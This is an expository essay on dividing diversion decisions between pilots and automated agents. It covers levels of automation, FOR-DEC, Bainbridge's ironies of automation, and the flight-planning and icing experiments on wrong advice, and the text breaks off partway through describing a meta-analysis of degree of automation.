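# Dividing a decision between pilot and artificial agent: human factors engineering for human–AI teams in safety-critical systems

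## The phases of a decision and the effects of automating them

Human factors engineering fits machines, procedures and workplaces to the people who use them. Much of the field developed around aircraft, and one of its oldest problems is function allocation, the choice of which tasks go to the human and which to the machine. For decades, cockpit automation did mostly physical work, such as holding a heading, while the pilot decided where to go. Software now also collects facts, ranks options and, in some aircraft, acts without the pilot's approval. Here, an agent is any machine that takes over part of a decision, whether it follows fixed rules or has learned its behaviour. How much can it take over before the pilot performs worse, especially when the agent is wrong?

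When a twin-engine airliner loses an engine in cruise, the pilots have little to decide in the first few minutes. One flies while the other works through a written checklist, and the aircraft descends to an altitude it can hold on one engine. The pilots must then decide where to land, which no checklist settles. The nearest airport might be fifteen minutes away with a short, wet runway. Another might be thirty minutes away with a long runway and a thunderstorm moving towards it. The planned destination might be more than an hour away.

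A diversion is a landing somewhere other than planned, and the crew's work on it has several steps. They fetch weather reports, runway data and closure notices, then work out what those facts imply, such as the landing distance on a wet surface at the present weight. Next they pick an airport. Finally, they reprogram the route, tell air traffic control and fly there. *Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024) describes today's tools for this work as cumbersome and poorly integrated. It also treats the diversion as a process that starts long before any failure, because pilots in normal flight keep track of their surroundings and have a plan B ready. An agent could therefore join well before the emergency or only at its very end.

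### Four phases and ten levels

In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) gave those pieces the names that most of the field still uses. The four phases, with their counterparts in the diversion, are information acquisition (fetching the weather), information analysis (computing the landing distance), decision and action selection (picking the airport), and action implementation (flying there).

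Each phase has its own level of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic, so a cockpit has a profile and no single setting. A present-day airliner might download weather by itself, compute a landing distance once a pilot types in the conditions, propose no airport at all, and then fly the chosen route on autopilot. (Later researchers squeezed such profiles into one number, the degree of automation, which rises with later phases and with higher levels within a phase.)

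The levels come from Sheridan and Verplank's (1978) *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a report on steering underwater vehicles remotely. The ten-step version that Parasuraman and colleagues adapted from it fits the selection phase best. The right-hand column below applies it to the engine failure.

| Level | What the machine does | After the engine failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | The crew finds and compares airports alone |
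| 2 | Offers a complete set of alternatives | It lists every airport within range |
| 3 | Narrows the set to a few | It lists three |
| 4 | Suggests one | It names one airport |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the human approves | It turns after the captain presses "accept" |
| 6 | Gives the human limited time for a veto, then acts | It turns in thirty seconds unless the crew stops it |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the human | It turns and announces the new destination |
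| 8 | Acts, and informs the human only on request | It turns; the crew has to ask why |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the human only if it sees fit | It turns, perhaps silently |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the human | The crew has no part in the choice |

The steps between levels differ greatly in size. From level 1 to level 4, only the list on the screen changes, and the crew still has to act. Between levels 5 and 6, the effect of not responding reverses. If the crew is too busy to respond to a proposed turn, the aircraft does not turn at level 5 but does at level 6. Above level 7, the levels differ only in what the crew learns afterwards. The numbers therefore only rank the levels, and an average of them would mean little.

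Sheridan remarked in 2000 that readers had taken the level descriptions more seriously than he expected. Other critics went further. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) lists their complaints that such taxonomies lack scientific grounding, assume a fixed division of labour, and treat human and machine as interchangeable parts. The report sides with the engineers David Kaber and Mica Endsley, who replied that levels can change during a task and that designers have to choose them anyway. The reply seems right as far as it goes, since a designer who refuses to name a level must still decide whether the system waits for the captain's approval. But it doesn't answer the complaint about interchangeable parts, because the ten-level scale doesn't describe what happens to the human at each level.

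### Where an airline's own routine does not fit

Pilots have their own way of dividing a decision, FOR-DEC, which stands for facts, options, risks and benefits, decision, execution and check. It came from a working group that Lufthansa set up in autumn 1992 with psychologists from DLR, the German Aerospace Center, to make crew teamwork teachable. *FOR-DEC* (Hörmann, 1994) presented it as a prescriptive model, meaning a routine that crews should follow rather than a description of what they do. *Decision-Making Tools for Aeronautical Teams* (Soll, Proske and colleagues, 2016) gives the question that goes with each step, and these questions roughly match the four phases.

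| FOR-DEC step | The crew's question | Nearest phase |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | What's the matter? | Acquisition and analysis together |
| Options | What kind of possibilities do we have? | The start of selection |
| Risks and benefits | What pleads for what? | Analysis and selection together |
| (the hyphen) | Have we missed anything? | None |
| Decision | What are we going to do? | Selection |
| Execution | Who does what, when, and how? | Implementation |
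| Check | Is everything still ok? | None; a fresh round of acquisition |

Some of the mismatches are harmless. "Facts" covers both reading a gauge and understanding it, which is not a problem if the designer remembers that a machine can do the first and leave the second to the crew. The options step is more awkward. In the four-phase model, listing airports and choosing one both belong to selection, and levels 2 to 4 of the scale differ in how many options the machine removes before the crew sees the list. A crew using FOR-DEC treats listing and choosing as separate steps and weighs the risks and benefits in between. A level-4 aid gives them a decision before they have listed and weighed the options themselves.

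The four-phase model also has no equivalent of the hyphen in FOR-DEC, which Hörmann's group added so that the crew would stop and ask whether anything essential was missing. The pause is meant to take time, and a designer who works only from the four-phase model could easily remove it to save that time. According to Soll and colleagues, the pause had already lapsed in airline practice, and they proposed replacing the hyphen with an exclamation mark to bring it back. One group at a workshop they ran saw the hyphen as also marking the point where the team stops working jointly and the captain decides. The four phases don't represent this authority to make a choice final either.

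The missing check matters most. Soll and colleagues describe Hapag-Lloyd flight 3378, which left Crete for Hannover on 12 July 2000 and could not retract its landing gear. The crew flew on with the gear down and, because of the extra drag, planned to land at Vienna. The copilot's later calculations showed less fuel than they had first estimated. They kept heading for Vienna, passed other airports on the way, ran out of fuel and glided to the ground about 600 metres short of the runway. Only a few people suffered minor injuries. Acquisition had worked, because someone in the cockpit had the new fuel figure, but the crew did not go back and reconsider their options in light of it. The Swiss civil aviation office, BAZL, describes in-flight decisions as a cycle for this reason, and says that FOR-DEC and competing models all describe essentially the same thing. An agent that covers all four phases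 once, then leaves the check to whoever happens to be looking, would have the same weakness.

FOR-DEC is a convention, though, and has been tested little. When Soll and colleagues wrote in 2016, they knew of no study that measured whether any such routine improves decisions in daily flying. Their evidence came from fourteen German-speaking pilots who answered open questions by e-mail, plus the workshop of twenty. Eleven of the pilots found the routine useful for complex situations or where they needed structure, and ten wanted a shorter version for urgent situations. With a fire on board, the crew needs to land at the nearest possible airport, and several pilots thought that reciting six steps would only make things worse. Experienced crews often recognise a situation and do what worked before, without comparing options. The airline Luxair replaced the hyphen with a small "e" for experience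 and added the question "Have we seen this before?" An aid designed to follow FOR-DEC closely may therefore be less suited to how crews actually decide.

### Choosing a level for each phase

The 2000 paper also sets out a design procedure. The designer first identifies which of the four phases a proposed system would automate and picks a provisional level of automation for each. The primary test is how this combination affects the human. Parasuraman's companion article of the same year, *Designing automation for human use*, lists mental workload, situation awareness, complacency and skill degradation as the areas to examine. If the provisional level causes problems in any of them, the designer changes it and tests again. A design that passes is then judged on secondary criteria, chiefly the machine's reliability and the consequences of a wrong decision or action. If it fails these, the designer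 goes back and chooses another level.

Engineers tend to begin with reliability and consider the pilot once the machine works. Parasuraman and colleagues evaluate the effects on the pilot first, which makes sense because greater reliability can also make a crew more complacent. A diversion aid that errs once in a thousand flights scores better on reliability, the secondary criterion, than one that errs once in twenty. It probably scores worse on complacency, since a crew that has never seen it fail has little reason to check it. Endsley calls this the automation conundrum: the more reliable and extensive the automation, the less likely its overseers are to be aware of critical information and able to take over. No setting satisfies every criterion at once. Parasuraman and colleagues' procedure makes the designer consider each criterion but doesn't say how to trade them off, which is less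 than the "objective basis" they promise in their abstract.

In the diversion case, the consequences of an error depend on the phase. Fetching a weather report twice does no harm, but committing a heavy aircraft on one engine to a short, wet runway may be impossible to undo. The same error rate is therefore tolerable in the first phase but not in the last two, so a designer can reasonably set a high level of automation for acquisition while requiring the captain's consent to any choice of airport.

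### How performance degrades, and how a simulator shows it

**Workload** is how much a task demands relative to the person's capacity. Researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire, most often NASA's Task Load Index, on which pilots rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance after each run. The questionnaire is easy to use, but it blurs peaks, because a pilot who had ninety frantic seconds in a quiet hour reports something in between. Experimenters therefore often add a small side task, such as responding to a light, and measure how much performance on it drops. Less workload isn't always better. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, warned in its 2003 human factors design standard that poorly designed automation reduces workload in cruise, when it is already low, and adds to it around take-off and landing, when pilots are busy.

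**Situation awareness** means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. A common way to measure it is to freeze the simulator at a moment the pilot can't predict, blank the screens and ask questions such as "Which airports are within range?", "Is the wind at the nearest one within limits?" and "How much fuel will remain on arrival?" These three questions test the three parts of the definition in order, and the score is the share of correct answers. Because freezing interrupts the flight, some experimenters instead ask the questions over the radio while the simulation runs and time the answers, though this adds to the pilot's workload. Researchers call a person "out of the loop" when their awareness falls because a machine is doing the task. The National Academies committee attributes this to poor monitoring, limited feedback from the machine and the lower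 engagement of someone who is only watching.

**Complacency** is checking the machine less than its reliability warrants. To measure it, an experimenter plants a fault, such as a fuel figure that is wrong on the aid's screen but right on the gauge, and records whether and how quickly the pilot notices. An eye tracker also records how often the pilot looked at the gauge. This measure is the hardest to interpret, because someone who rarely checks an instrument that almost never fails may be allocating attention sensibly. Calling that complacency requires a standard for how often a careful person would have looked, which experimenters do not always supply.

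**Skill loss** builds up over months, so most simulator studies are too short to measure it. Researchers can switch the automation off, measure how far pilots stray from the intended path, and compare those who often fly by hand with those who seldom do, but these groups usually differ in other ways too. A related measure, takeover time, can be recorded in a single session. It runs from the moment of failure to either the first correct control input or stable flight. Stable flight is the better endpoint because a pilot can take the controls within a second and make things worse.

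**Overreliance** is following the agent where the human would have done better not to. Zhang and colleagues pair it with underreliance, which is rejecting the agent where following it would have helped. The standard measure is the share of wrong advice that people follow:

$$\text{overreliance rate} = \frac{\text{trials in which the pilot followed wrong advice}}{\text{all trials with wrong advice}}$$

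The rate at which pilots accept wrong recommendations is misleading on its own, because it includes errors they would have made without the aid. Suppose twenty pilots receive a recommendation for the wrong airport and twelve accept it, a rate of 60%. If five of twenty pilots with no aid choose that same airport, the advice accounts for 35 percentage points and ordinary human error for the rest. Separating the two requires the unaided group. The rate should also be reported with the share of correct recommendations rejected, because a pilot who ignores all advice would have a perfect rate of zero. Both rates affect whether the team achieves the complementary performance designers hope for, in which human and machine together do better than either alone. Controlled studies often fail to find it, as Zhang and colleagues note.

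Some of these measures can improve while others worsen in the same experiment. An aid that proposes an airport may lower workload and shorten the decision but worsen the pilot's answers to the freeze questions. If researchers reported only workload and decision time, the aid would appear successful.

### From Fitts's list to Bainbridge's ironies

An earlier, simpler method gave each task to whichever party was better at it. Designers drew this rule from a 1951 report on air traffic control, edited by the psychologist Paul Fitts, that compared what people and machines do well. Fitts and his co-authors credited humans with detecting faint signals, perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts at the right time, reasoning inductively and exercising judgement. They credited machines with speed, force, repetition, computation and handling many operations at once. Under this rule,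 the machine would compute landing distances after the engine failure and the captain would judge the thunderstorm.

The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge identified a gap in the rule. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which mainly concerns process plants, examines what remains for the operator after the designer has automated everything that can be automated. The operator is left with an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate, plus the duty to watch the machine and step in when it fails.

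Taking over from automation requires skill, and physical skills fade without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting with a few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and oscillates around the target. After months of only monitoring, an experienced operator can perform like an inexperienced one. Automation also tends to hand back control when something unusual is wrong, which is when the operator needs more skill and a lighter workload than average. Knowledge fades too, since people easily retrieve what they use often. Operators also need a current picture of what the process is doing, which training cannot supply. Bainbridge observed that manual operators came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to build this picture, but a pilot whose agent hands back control in the middle of a diversion does not have that time.

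Monitoring an automated system is no easier. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can monitor the system instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. If the designers installed the computer because it decides better and faster than a person, the person cannot check its decisions as it makes them. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". In the same year, the National Research Council's *Research Needs for Human Factors* (1983) described the spread of jobs with very high responsibility and very little to do.

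This undermines the assumption in Fitts's approach that the human abilities on the list are fixed. Good judgement about thunderstorms depends on having followed the weather, the fuel and the aircraft for the past hour. If a machine takes over the routine work because it does it better, the judgement that the list credits to humans gets worse. Bainbridge, drawing on earlier critics, wrote that the list leaves out how human and computer fit together and how to maintain the operator's skill and motivation.

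Bainbridge's paper is mainly an argument, and some of the few experiments it cites count against it. In one simulator study, manual control of a single loop was better, but the autopilot improved overall performance in the complex setting of a cockpit. In another, pilots using the autopilot reported shallower planning when the problem was in the environment and more planning when it was in the aircraft, presumably because the autopilot freed them to think. The second result supports letting a machine fly after the engine failure while the crew chooses the airport. Bainbridge's ironies are not an argument against this division, because they arise when the human is left to supervise the same phase that the machine has taken over.

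She also saw that the remedies have drawbacks. The most successful automatic systems, which least often need operators to intervene, may need the greatest investment in operator training. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, apply this point to human factors as a discipline, arguing that its standard answers (training, procedures, design and more automation) can worsen the problems they are meant to solve.

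### An agent with a goal of its own

Nearly everything so far concerns machines that follow rules written by people. A conventional autopilot in altitude-hold mode uses a fixed rule to correct deviations from the altitude the pilot selected. Pilots can get confused about which mode is active, but once they know the mode and the target, they can predict what the aircraft should do next and tell that something is wrong if it does something else.

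A goal-driven agent receives only a high-level goal from a person and chooses its own actions to reach it. The National Academies committee places this at one end of a range, with a person controlling every step at the other end. Systems that a person programs in detail and "playbooks" from which a person picks a preset pattern of behaviour fall in between. Goal-based control should save the person work, but the committee expects it may also lower situation awareness and make people less likely to notice when they need to intervene. It lists this as a question for research.

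A simple example shows where the difficulty comes from. An agent chooses the airport with the lowest total of flying time in minutes plus a runway penalty multiplied by a weight *w*. Airport A is 20 minutes away with a penalty of 3, and airport B is 35 minutes away with a penalty of 1.

$$C_A = 20 + 3w \qquad C_B = 35 + w$$

The two costs are equal at *w* = 7.5. With a weight of 7 the agent chooses A (41 against 42), and with a weight of 8 it chooses B (43 against 44). A headwind that adds two minutes to the flight to A would also make the agent choose B at a weight of 7. The captain sees the same two airports but cannot foresee the switch without knowing the weight and doing the calculation. Even so, this agent is transparent, since an engineer can look up *w* and print it in a manual.

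Whether an agent has learned its behaviour is separate from whether it pursues a goal. A planner with a hand-written scoring formula pursues a goal without having learned anything, while an image recogniser trained to spot runways has learned its behaviour but doesn't pursue a goal. When an agent has learned to pursue a goal, its trade-off between time and runway length comes from training and may not exist as a number anywhere. Tests show only what the agent did in the situations tested, and retraining can change its answer in a situation where the crew had come to rely on it.

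The FAA's 2003 standard requires automated systems to behave predictably so that people who know what correct operation looks like can recognise faults more easily. Unexpected behaviour is weaker evidence of a fault when the agent is learned and goal-driven. If the agent turns away from the airport the crew expected, it may have malfunctioned, or it may have found a better plan that they don't yet understand. It may also be working as built towards an objective that leaves out something they care about, such as getting a sick passenger to an airport near a hospital. These cases look the same to the captain for the first minute or so, but they call for different responses, and overruling the agent is a mistake if it has found a better plan.

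Bainbridge argued in 1983, with far simpler computers in mind, that if a human must monitor the details of a machine's decisions, the machine has to use methods and criteria the human can follow, and work at a rate the human can follow, even where this is not the most technically efficient approach. This requirement can conflict with the use of learned agents, which designers usually choose for their efficiency.

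## Advice in flight planning and in icing: two early experiments

In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) tested whether an expert with the final say can reject a machine's bad suggestions. They gave airline pilots a route planner with the known flaw of treating weather forecasts as certain. The planner followed fixed rules and could propose a route but not fly one.

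### Three versions of one planner

En-route planning means changing an aircraft's route in flight because of weather, traffic, a sick passenger or a mechanical fault. The researchers' program, the Flight-Planning Test Bed, ran on a Macintosh with two colour monitors. One showed a map of the United States with the aircraft, its possible routes and the weather, current or forecast for an hour ahead. The other listed the legs of a route and compared up to four routes by fuel, flying time and distance.

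In the sketching version, the pilot drew a route by clicking from one navigation point to the next, and the computer filled in altitudes, fuel and arrival times. The request version added a search tool. The pilot set limits on turbulence and precipitation, and the computer found the shortest route within them. The automatic version had both tools and also opened each case by displaying a route that avoided all forecast turbulence and precipitation.

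In the four-phase model, every version automated some acquisition and analysis, and the request and automatic versions also automated part of selection. Both of these are at level 4 of the ten-level scale, where the machine suggests one option. They differ in whether the pilot has to ask for the suggestion, which the scale doesn't capture.

Thirty pilots from eight major airlines took part, ten per version. All were men, and on average they had flown 9,300 hours commercially and 1,800 in military aircraft. Each spent about an hour and a half learning his version and then worked through four cases, thinking aloud. Layton and colleagues found no apparent link between a pilot's experience and how well he did.

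The table gives the number of pilots, out of ten in each version, who made the choice named at the top of the column.

| Version | Case 1: flew the computer's route | Case 2: chose the faster, northern side | Case 3: flew the computer's poor route | Case 4: went north |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sketching | 2 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| Request | 9 | 9 | 3 | 5 |
| Automatic | 9 | 10 | 4 | 7 |

(The sketching pilots never saw the computer's route. Those counted in the first and third columns drew the same one themselves.)

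### Good suggestions, and what they displaced

In the first case, a flight out of Portland met a solid line of thunderstorms, and all thirty pilots went around it to the north. Most of the pilots who could get a suggestion from the computer took its route, which passed fairly close to the storm, while six of the ten using the sketching version stayed further away. The difference between versions was statistically significant (p < 0.004). Layton and colleagues considered both choices reasonable.

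The pilots' spoken comments suggest a reason for the difference. Pilots who sketched their own routes had to build them leg by leg. At one navigation point they had to choose between turning towards the destination, close to the storm, and continuing north for another leg. To decide, they zoomed in, saw how near the first option came to the forecast storm, and began to wonder what would happen if the forecast was wrong. One began, "If the system moved further north". Pilots who were given a complete route looked at it on the national map, checked the fuel and the arrival time, and accepted it. Eighteen of the twenty did this without looking closely at the choice between turning and continuing north.

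The researchers hadn't foreseen this result. They had predicted in general terms that automatic suggestions would make pilots think less about uncertain forecasts, but they did not notice that this applied to their first case. By their own account, they had made the same omission as the pilots who used the automatic version. They concluded that general predictions about a design are not enough and that designers must also work through specific scenarios.

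The suggestions clearly helped in the second case. The storm looked smaller on its southern side, but there were headwinds to the south and tailwinds to the north. Four of the sketching pilots went south, a route that used about 3% more fuel and took eight minutes longer. Three sketching pilots had never opened the wind map. The computer's suggestion accounted for the wind, and nineteen of the twenty pilots who could get it went north.

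The fourth case had no clearly right answer. Going north saved three minutes and 368 pounds of fuel, but the storm was drifting that way and pilots normally pass upwind of a thunderstorm. The version of the tool made no significant difference. Layton and colleagues thought this might be because there were so few plausible routes.

### The poor suggestion

The third case was designed to expose the flaw. Two minutes into a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, the pilot faced thunderstorms scattered over a wide area. Some reached 43,000 feet, and the aircraft couldn't climb above 33,000. The automatic version proposed an eastern route between two severe storms. The forecast showed a gap there, but summer storms in Texas are volatile and these two could have merged. A western route was the better choice. The request version also produced the eastern route if the pilot asked for no turbulence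 or precipitation, but produced the western one if he accepted a little of each.

One sketching pilot chose the eastern route, compared with three pilots using the request version and four using the automatic version. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a NASA report on the same experiment, Smith, McCoy and colleagues wrote that one design "caused four times as many pilots" to accept a poor plan. That claim rests on a difference of only three pilots. Layton and colleagues used a chi-square test for the route choices in the first two cases but reported none for the third. Applied to these counts, the test gives a p-value of about 0.30, meaning that differences at least this large would occur in roughly three in ten experiments even if the version made no difference.

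In the automatic version, 40% of the pilots accepted the poor route, but 10% of the sketching pilots arrived at it without a suggestion, so the difference attributable to the suggestion is 30 percentage points. This calculation doesn't work for the request version, because a pilot who entered looser limits would never have seen the eastern route.

The argument that the suggestion did harm therefore depends mostly on how the pilots reached their decisions. Nine of the ten pilots in the automatic version, who were given the bad suggestion, worked out detailed routes on more than one side of the weather. Five of the sketching pilots and three with the request version did so, and the difference was statistically significant. The pilots in the automatic version therefore didn't accept the suggestion blindly, although four of the ten still flew it.

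Several of them made the same mistake. After seeing the eastern suggestion, they drew or requested a western route and found moderate turbulence in the last third of the flight. They rejected the western route for that reason alone and, having no other candidate, went back to the suggestion. One of them had compared the fuel and flying time of the suggested route with those of the original before he looked at any weather. His western route had moderate turbulence only up to 29,000 feet, and the aircraft could have flown above it. A pilot using the request version did raise his altitude on a western route for this reason. When asked afterwards, the first pilot said he preferred the western route to the one he had chosen.

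So the pilots tested the western route but accepted the eastern one by default. They showed no sign of asking what would happen if the gap between the storms closed. Layton and colleagues call "overreliance" too shallow a label because it describes the outcome but gives a designer no idea what to change. The word is still useful for counting errors, but their objection is a good one. Telling these pilots to check the computer's suggestion against alternatives would not have helped, since they were already doing so.

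Pilots who sketched their own routes sometimes chose badly too. The one who chose the eastern route had picked each leg only by which next point was further from the nearest storm, and this led him between the two severe storms. He too said afterwards that the western route was clearly better. Another sketching pilot went east around the entire storm system and used 24% more fuel than the western route needed.

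### Dispatchers, and the order of events

The researchers repeated the experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, the ground staff who plan flights and follow their progress. *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems* (Smith, McCoy and Layton, 1997) covers these dispatchers and thirty pilots. The pilots appear to be those of the 1994 paper, which would leave only the dispatchers as new evidence. "Brittleness" here means a system's tendency to fail in situations that its designers did not anticipate or had deliberately simplified. The usual safeguard is to have a person make the final decision, and the paper examines how far the machine itself weakens that safeguard.

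Smith and colleagues conclude that a suggestion which arrives early in a person's own work on a problem affects how they assess the situation as well as how they evaluate the options. If a wrong suggestion affects which maps an expert opens, how closely they look and which doubts occur to them, they may never gather the facts that would show it to be wrong. In FOR-DEC terms, a proposed decision has then changed the facts step. This is harder to correct than a bad option added to a list, which an expert could strike off in a few seconds.

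This account suggests that letting people study the problem before they see the machine's answer could reduce the harm. In *Weasel*, a paper on a tool that helps military analysts anticipate an enemy's moves, Hayes, Larson and Ravinder summarise the 1997 study as finding that the harm seemed smaller when people explored first. They set out to check whether the same was true in their own field.

The results from the thirty pilots offer little support for this remedy. If timing were decisive, the request version should have done much better than the automatic one in the third case, but the difference was a single pilot. The request version was a poor test of timing, though, because nothing made the pilot think before he asked. In the first case, one pilot decided to go north before he used the search tool, which then suggested the same. In the third case, another glanced at the weather, asked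 for a route straight away and studied the storms only afterwards, though he did end up going west. A proper test would control when the suggestion appears and vary nothing else.

Layton and colleagues also suggested that the computer could show the best route on each side of a storm, so that the pilot would have to look at the weather to choose. It could warn of routes that pass too close to a developing problem, or leave them out of its suggestions. They cautioned that even with these remedies, people may consider only the routes they are shown and miss a better one, or fail to notice that one of those shown is poor. Hayes and colleagues note that the 1997 study did not test two such ideas, showing several options at once and having the computer criticise a plan the human has made.

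### Ice: a description or an instruction

A pilot whose aircraft picks up ice may have seconds to respond, and the right response depends on where the ice is. Ice on the wing reduces lift and can make the wing stall, and the pilot recovers by lowering the nose and adding power. The tailplane, the small horizontal surface at the back, normally pushes the tail down, and the pilot can't see it from most cockpits. If ice makes the tailplane stall, the nose drops by itself, and the pilot has to pull back and partly retract the flaps. Lowering the nose makes a tail stall worse.

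A machine can help in two obvious ways. A **status display** shows the condition of the aircraft, such as ice on the tailplane, and leaves the response to the pilot. A **command display** shows the response, such as "pull back" or "retract flaps". In the four-phase model, a status display automates analysis, and a command display also automates selection.

In *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection under Time Pressure and Uncertainty*, Sarter and Schroeder (2001) compared both displays with a baseline in which pilots had no aid. They varied the accuracy of the information within subjects, so each pilot received correct information in some icing encounters and wrong information in others. They also varied how familiar the icing condition was, when the ice began to form and whether the autopilot was on.

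Pilots handled the icing encounter better when either display gave them correct information. When the information was wrong, they did worse than pilots with no aid, and the drop was particularly large with the command display and in unfamiliar icing conditions.

Sarter and Schroeder recommend status displays for high-risk work "unless perfect reliability of a decision aid can be assumed". That sounds overcautious, since an aid that is right 99 times in 100 might well be worth having. A little arithmetic shows when the condition makes sense. Suppose a display is right in a share *p* of encounters, improves performance by *G* when it is right and worsens it by *L* when it is wrong. Its average benefit over no aid is

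$$B = pG - (1-p)L$$

which is positive when

$$p > \frac{L}{G+L}$$

In a made-up example where an aid gains 20 points when it is right and loses 20 when it is wrong, it needs to be right half the time to be worth having. If a wrong answer loses 60 points, it needs to be right three-quarters of the time. A command display could be well above either threshold and still be a worse choice than a status display. If both displays bring the same gain when they are right, the one with the smaller loss is better whenever reliability is below 100%, the condition that Sarter and Schroeder state. If commands bring a larger gain, perhaps because they save the pilot a step when time is short, the command display is better above some level of reliability. To find that level, a designer would need to know the gain and loss for each display.

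The calculation also treats *p* as constant, which it probably isn't. An icing system is more likely to be wrong in conditions its designers did not anticipate, and those will often be unfamiliar to the pilot too. Sarter and Schroeder found that wrong information did more harm in unfamiliar conditions. A system could therefore be 95% reliable on average but much less reliable in the encounters where errors do the most harm.

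A wrong command is worse than a wrong status, plausibly because the pilot can compare a status message with other evidence. If the display shows ice on the wing but the control column does not feel as it would in a wing stall, the pilot has a reason to doubt the display before acting. To check the command "lower the nose", the pilot first has to work out what condition the command was based on. A wrong status can still lead to the wrong action, because a pilot who believes a false report of ice on the wing will logically choose the recovery for a wing stall.

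Instructions can hinder a crew even when the display isn't reporting false faults, as an accident in 2010 illustrates. An engine on Qantas flight 32, an Airbus A380, broke apart shortly after take-off from Singapore, and debris damaged many of the aircraft's systems. *Autonomous, Context-Sensitive, Task Management Systems and Decision Support Tools I* (Mosier, Fischer and colleagues, 2017) describes how the crew spent more than 90 minutes responding to messages on the aircraft's central monitoring display, which lists faults together with the actions to take. The display could not adapt its instructions to the overall situation, and it often directed the crew to repeat the same actions while a fuel leak left the aircraft increasingly unbalanced. Eventually the crew set the action items aside and worked out which systems still functioned, and only then could they plan the landing. In effect,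 they replaced a command display with a status display of their own. This is a single case with an unusually experienced crew, and it doesn't show how often the same instructions help.

Designers of icing aids were already considering displays closer to status displays. *Presenting in-flight icing information* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2002) describes an Ice Management System, then under development, that would inform crews about the onset and growth of ice and its effects on the aircraft's handling and performance.

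### How far the two experiments support each other

Both experiments seem to show that wrong help does more damage when the machine selects an option than when it only supplies facts. But they differ in so many ways that the icing result can't simply count as confirmation of the flight-planning result.

The most obvious difference is the time available. The route planners sat at a desk with no aircraft to fly and could draw six routes before choosing one, as two of the sketching pilots did in the third case. A pilot in an icing encounter has no time for such a search, so the proposed mechanism, in which a suggestion steers the search for evidence, can hardly apply. The pilots given the wrong icing command may simply have obeyed it because obeying was quick. Early advice that distorts an investigation and urgent advice that replaces one would produce similar error counts, but a designer would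 have to treat them differently. Giving people time to examine the evidence first might reduce the distortion, but it would be useless when the situation is too urgent to investigate.

The pilots in the two experiments also had different grounds for trusting the machine. Layton and colleagues gave everyone the cases in the same order, so a pilot with the automatic version had already seen two suggestions, both sound, before receiving the poor one. Given that record, accepting the third suggestion was not unreasonable. In the icing study, each pilot received both correct and wrong information from the same aid. Neither experiment tested what a crew would do if it knew from long use how often the machine failed and in which conditions.

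Wrong advice was also easier to detect in the flight-planning study than in the icing study. Anyone who zoomed in on the eastern route could see the storms on both sides of it, whereas a pilot can't see ice on the tailplane and has to infer it from how the aircraft behaves. Following the wrong advice was therefore more of a lapse in flight planning.

Finally, the flight-planning experiment varied more than the phase. The sketching version withheld a proposal, but it also made the pilot build a route leg by leg, and Layton and colleagues attribute the result in the first case to that work. A version that withheld proposals without requiring pilots to build the route themselves might have protected nobody. The icing study comes closer to comparing phases alone, because both displays concerned the same ice at the same moment and differed in whether they described it or prescribed a response.

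These findings reflect the tools of their day. The 1994 planner failed because its designers gave it no way to represent an uncertain forecast, and a planner that weighs the chance of a storm growing could avoid that mistake. Layton and colleagues' view that fully automating such planning would remain infeasible "for the foreseeable future" was also based on the technology of the time. The effect on the human has been more durable. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025), a commentary by researchers who have studied human–AI collaboration in safety-critical settings since 2020, describes a tendency for bad AI predictions to make experts perform worse across disciplines. Later researchers have pooled experiments on the degree of automation, and in 2024 Zhang and colleagues returned to the pilot's choice of route and airport with newer tools.

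## A meta-analysis of eighteen experiments and the dispute over it

The flight-planning and icing experiments differ too much to confirm each other, but a pattern across many such experiments would be stronger evidence. In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey looked for one in a meta-analysis, a study that combines the results of earlier studies. They gathered 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation, in domains such as process control, air traffic control and drone routing. The participants were students in all but four of the experiments.

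Their hypothesis was the "lumberjack effect", named after the idea that taller trees fall harder. The more of a task a machine does, the more it should help while it works, and the worse people should perform when it stops working.

### How to rank two designs

Within each experiment, Onnasch and colleagues ranked a design higher if it reached a later phase, a higher level within a phase, or both. They always ranked working without the machine as zero. Here are the ranks for two imaginary diversion aids.

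| Design | Fetches the weather | Computes landing distance | Chooses the airport | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | Crew | Crew | Crew | 0 |
| Aid A | Machine | Machine | Crew | 1 |
| Aid B | Machine | Machine | Machine proposes one | 2 |

They then ranked the results, treating two designs as tied unless the original experimenters had found a statistically significant difference. Suppose both aids suddenly go dark. Crews used to aid B now perform significantly worse than the others, while crews used to aid A do about as well as those who never had an aid. Kendall's tau, a correlation for ranks, compares every pair of designs:

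$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{\sqrt{P_x P_y}} = \frac{0 - 2}{\sqrt{3 \times 2}} \approx -0.82$$

*C* is the number of pairs in which the more automated design has better performance, and *D* is the number in which it has worse performance. *P<sub>x</sub>* is the number of pairs that differ in automation rank (all three), and *P<sub>y</sub>* is the number that differ in performance (two). The result can range from −1 to +1. Onnasch and colleagues averaged this result across experiments.

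The calculation ignores the size of the difference, so tau would be −0.82 whether Aid B's crews were five seconds or five minutes slower. An experiment too small to detect a real effect contributes a zero. Onnasch and colleagues used ranks because the original papers seldom reported effect sizes, and acknowledged that the method may understate the trends.

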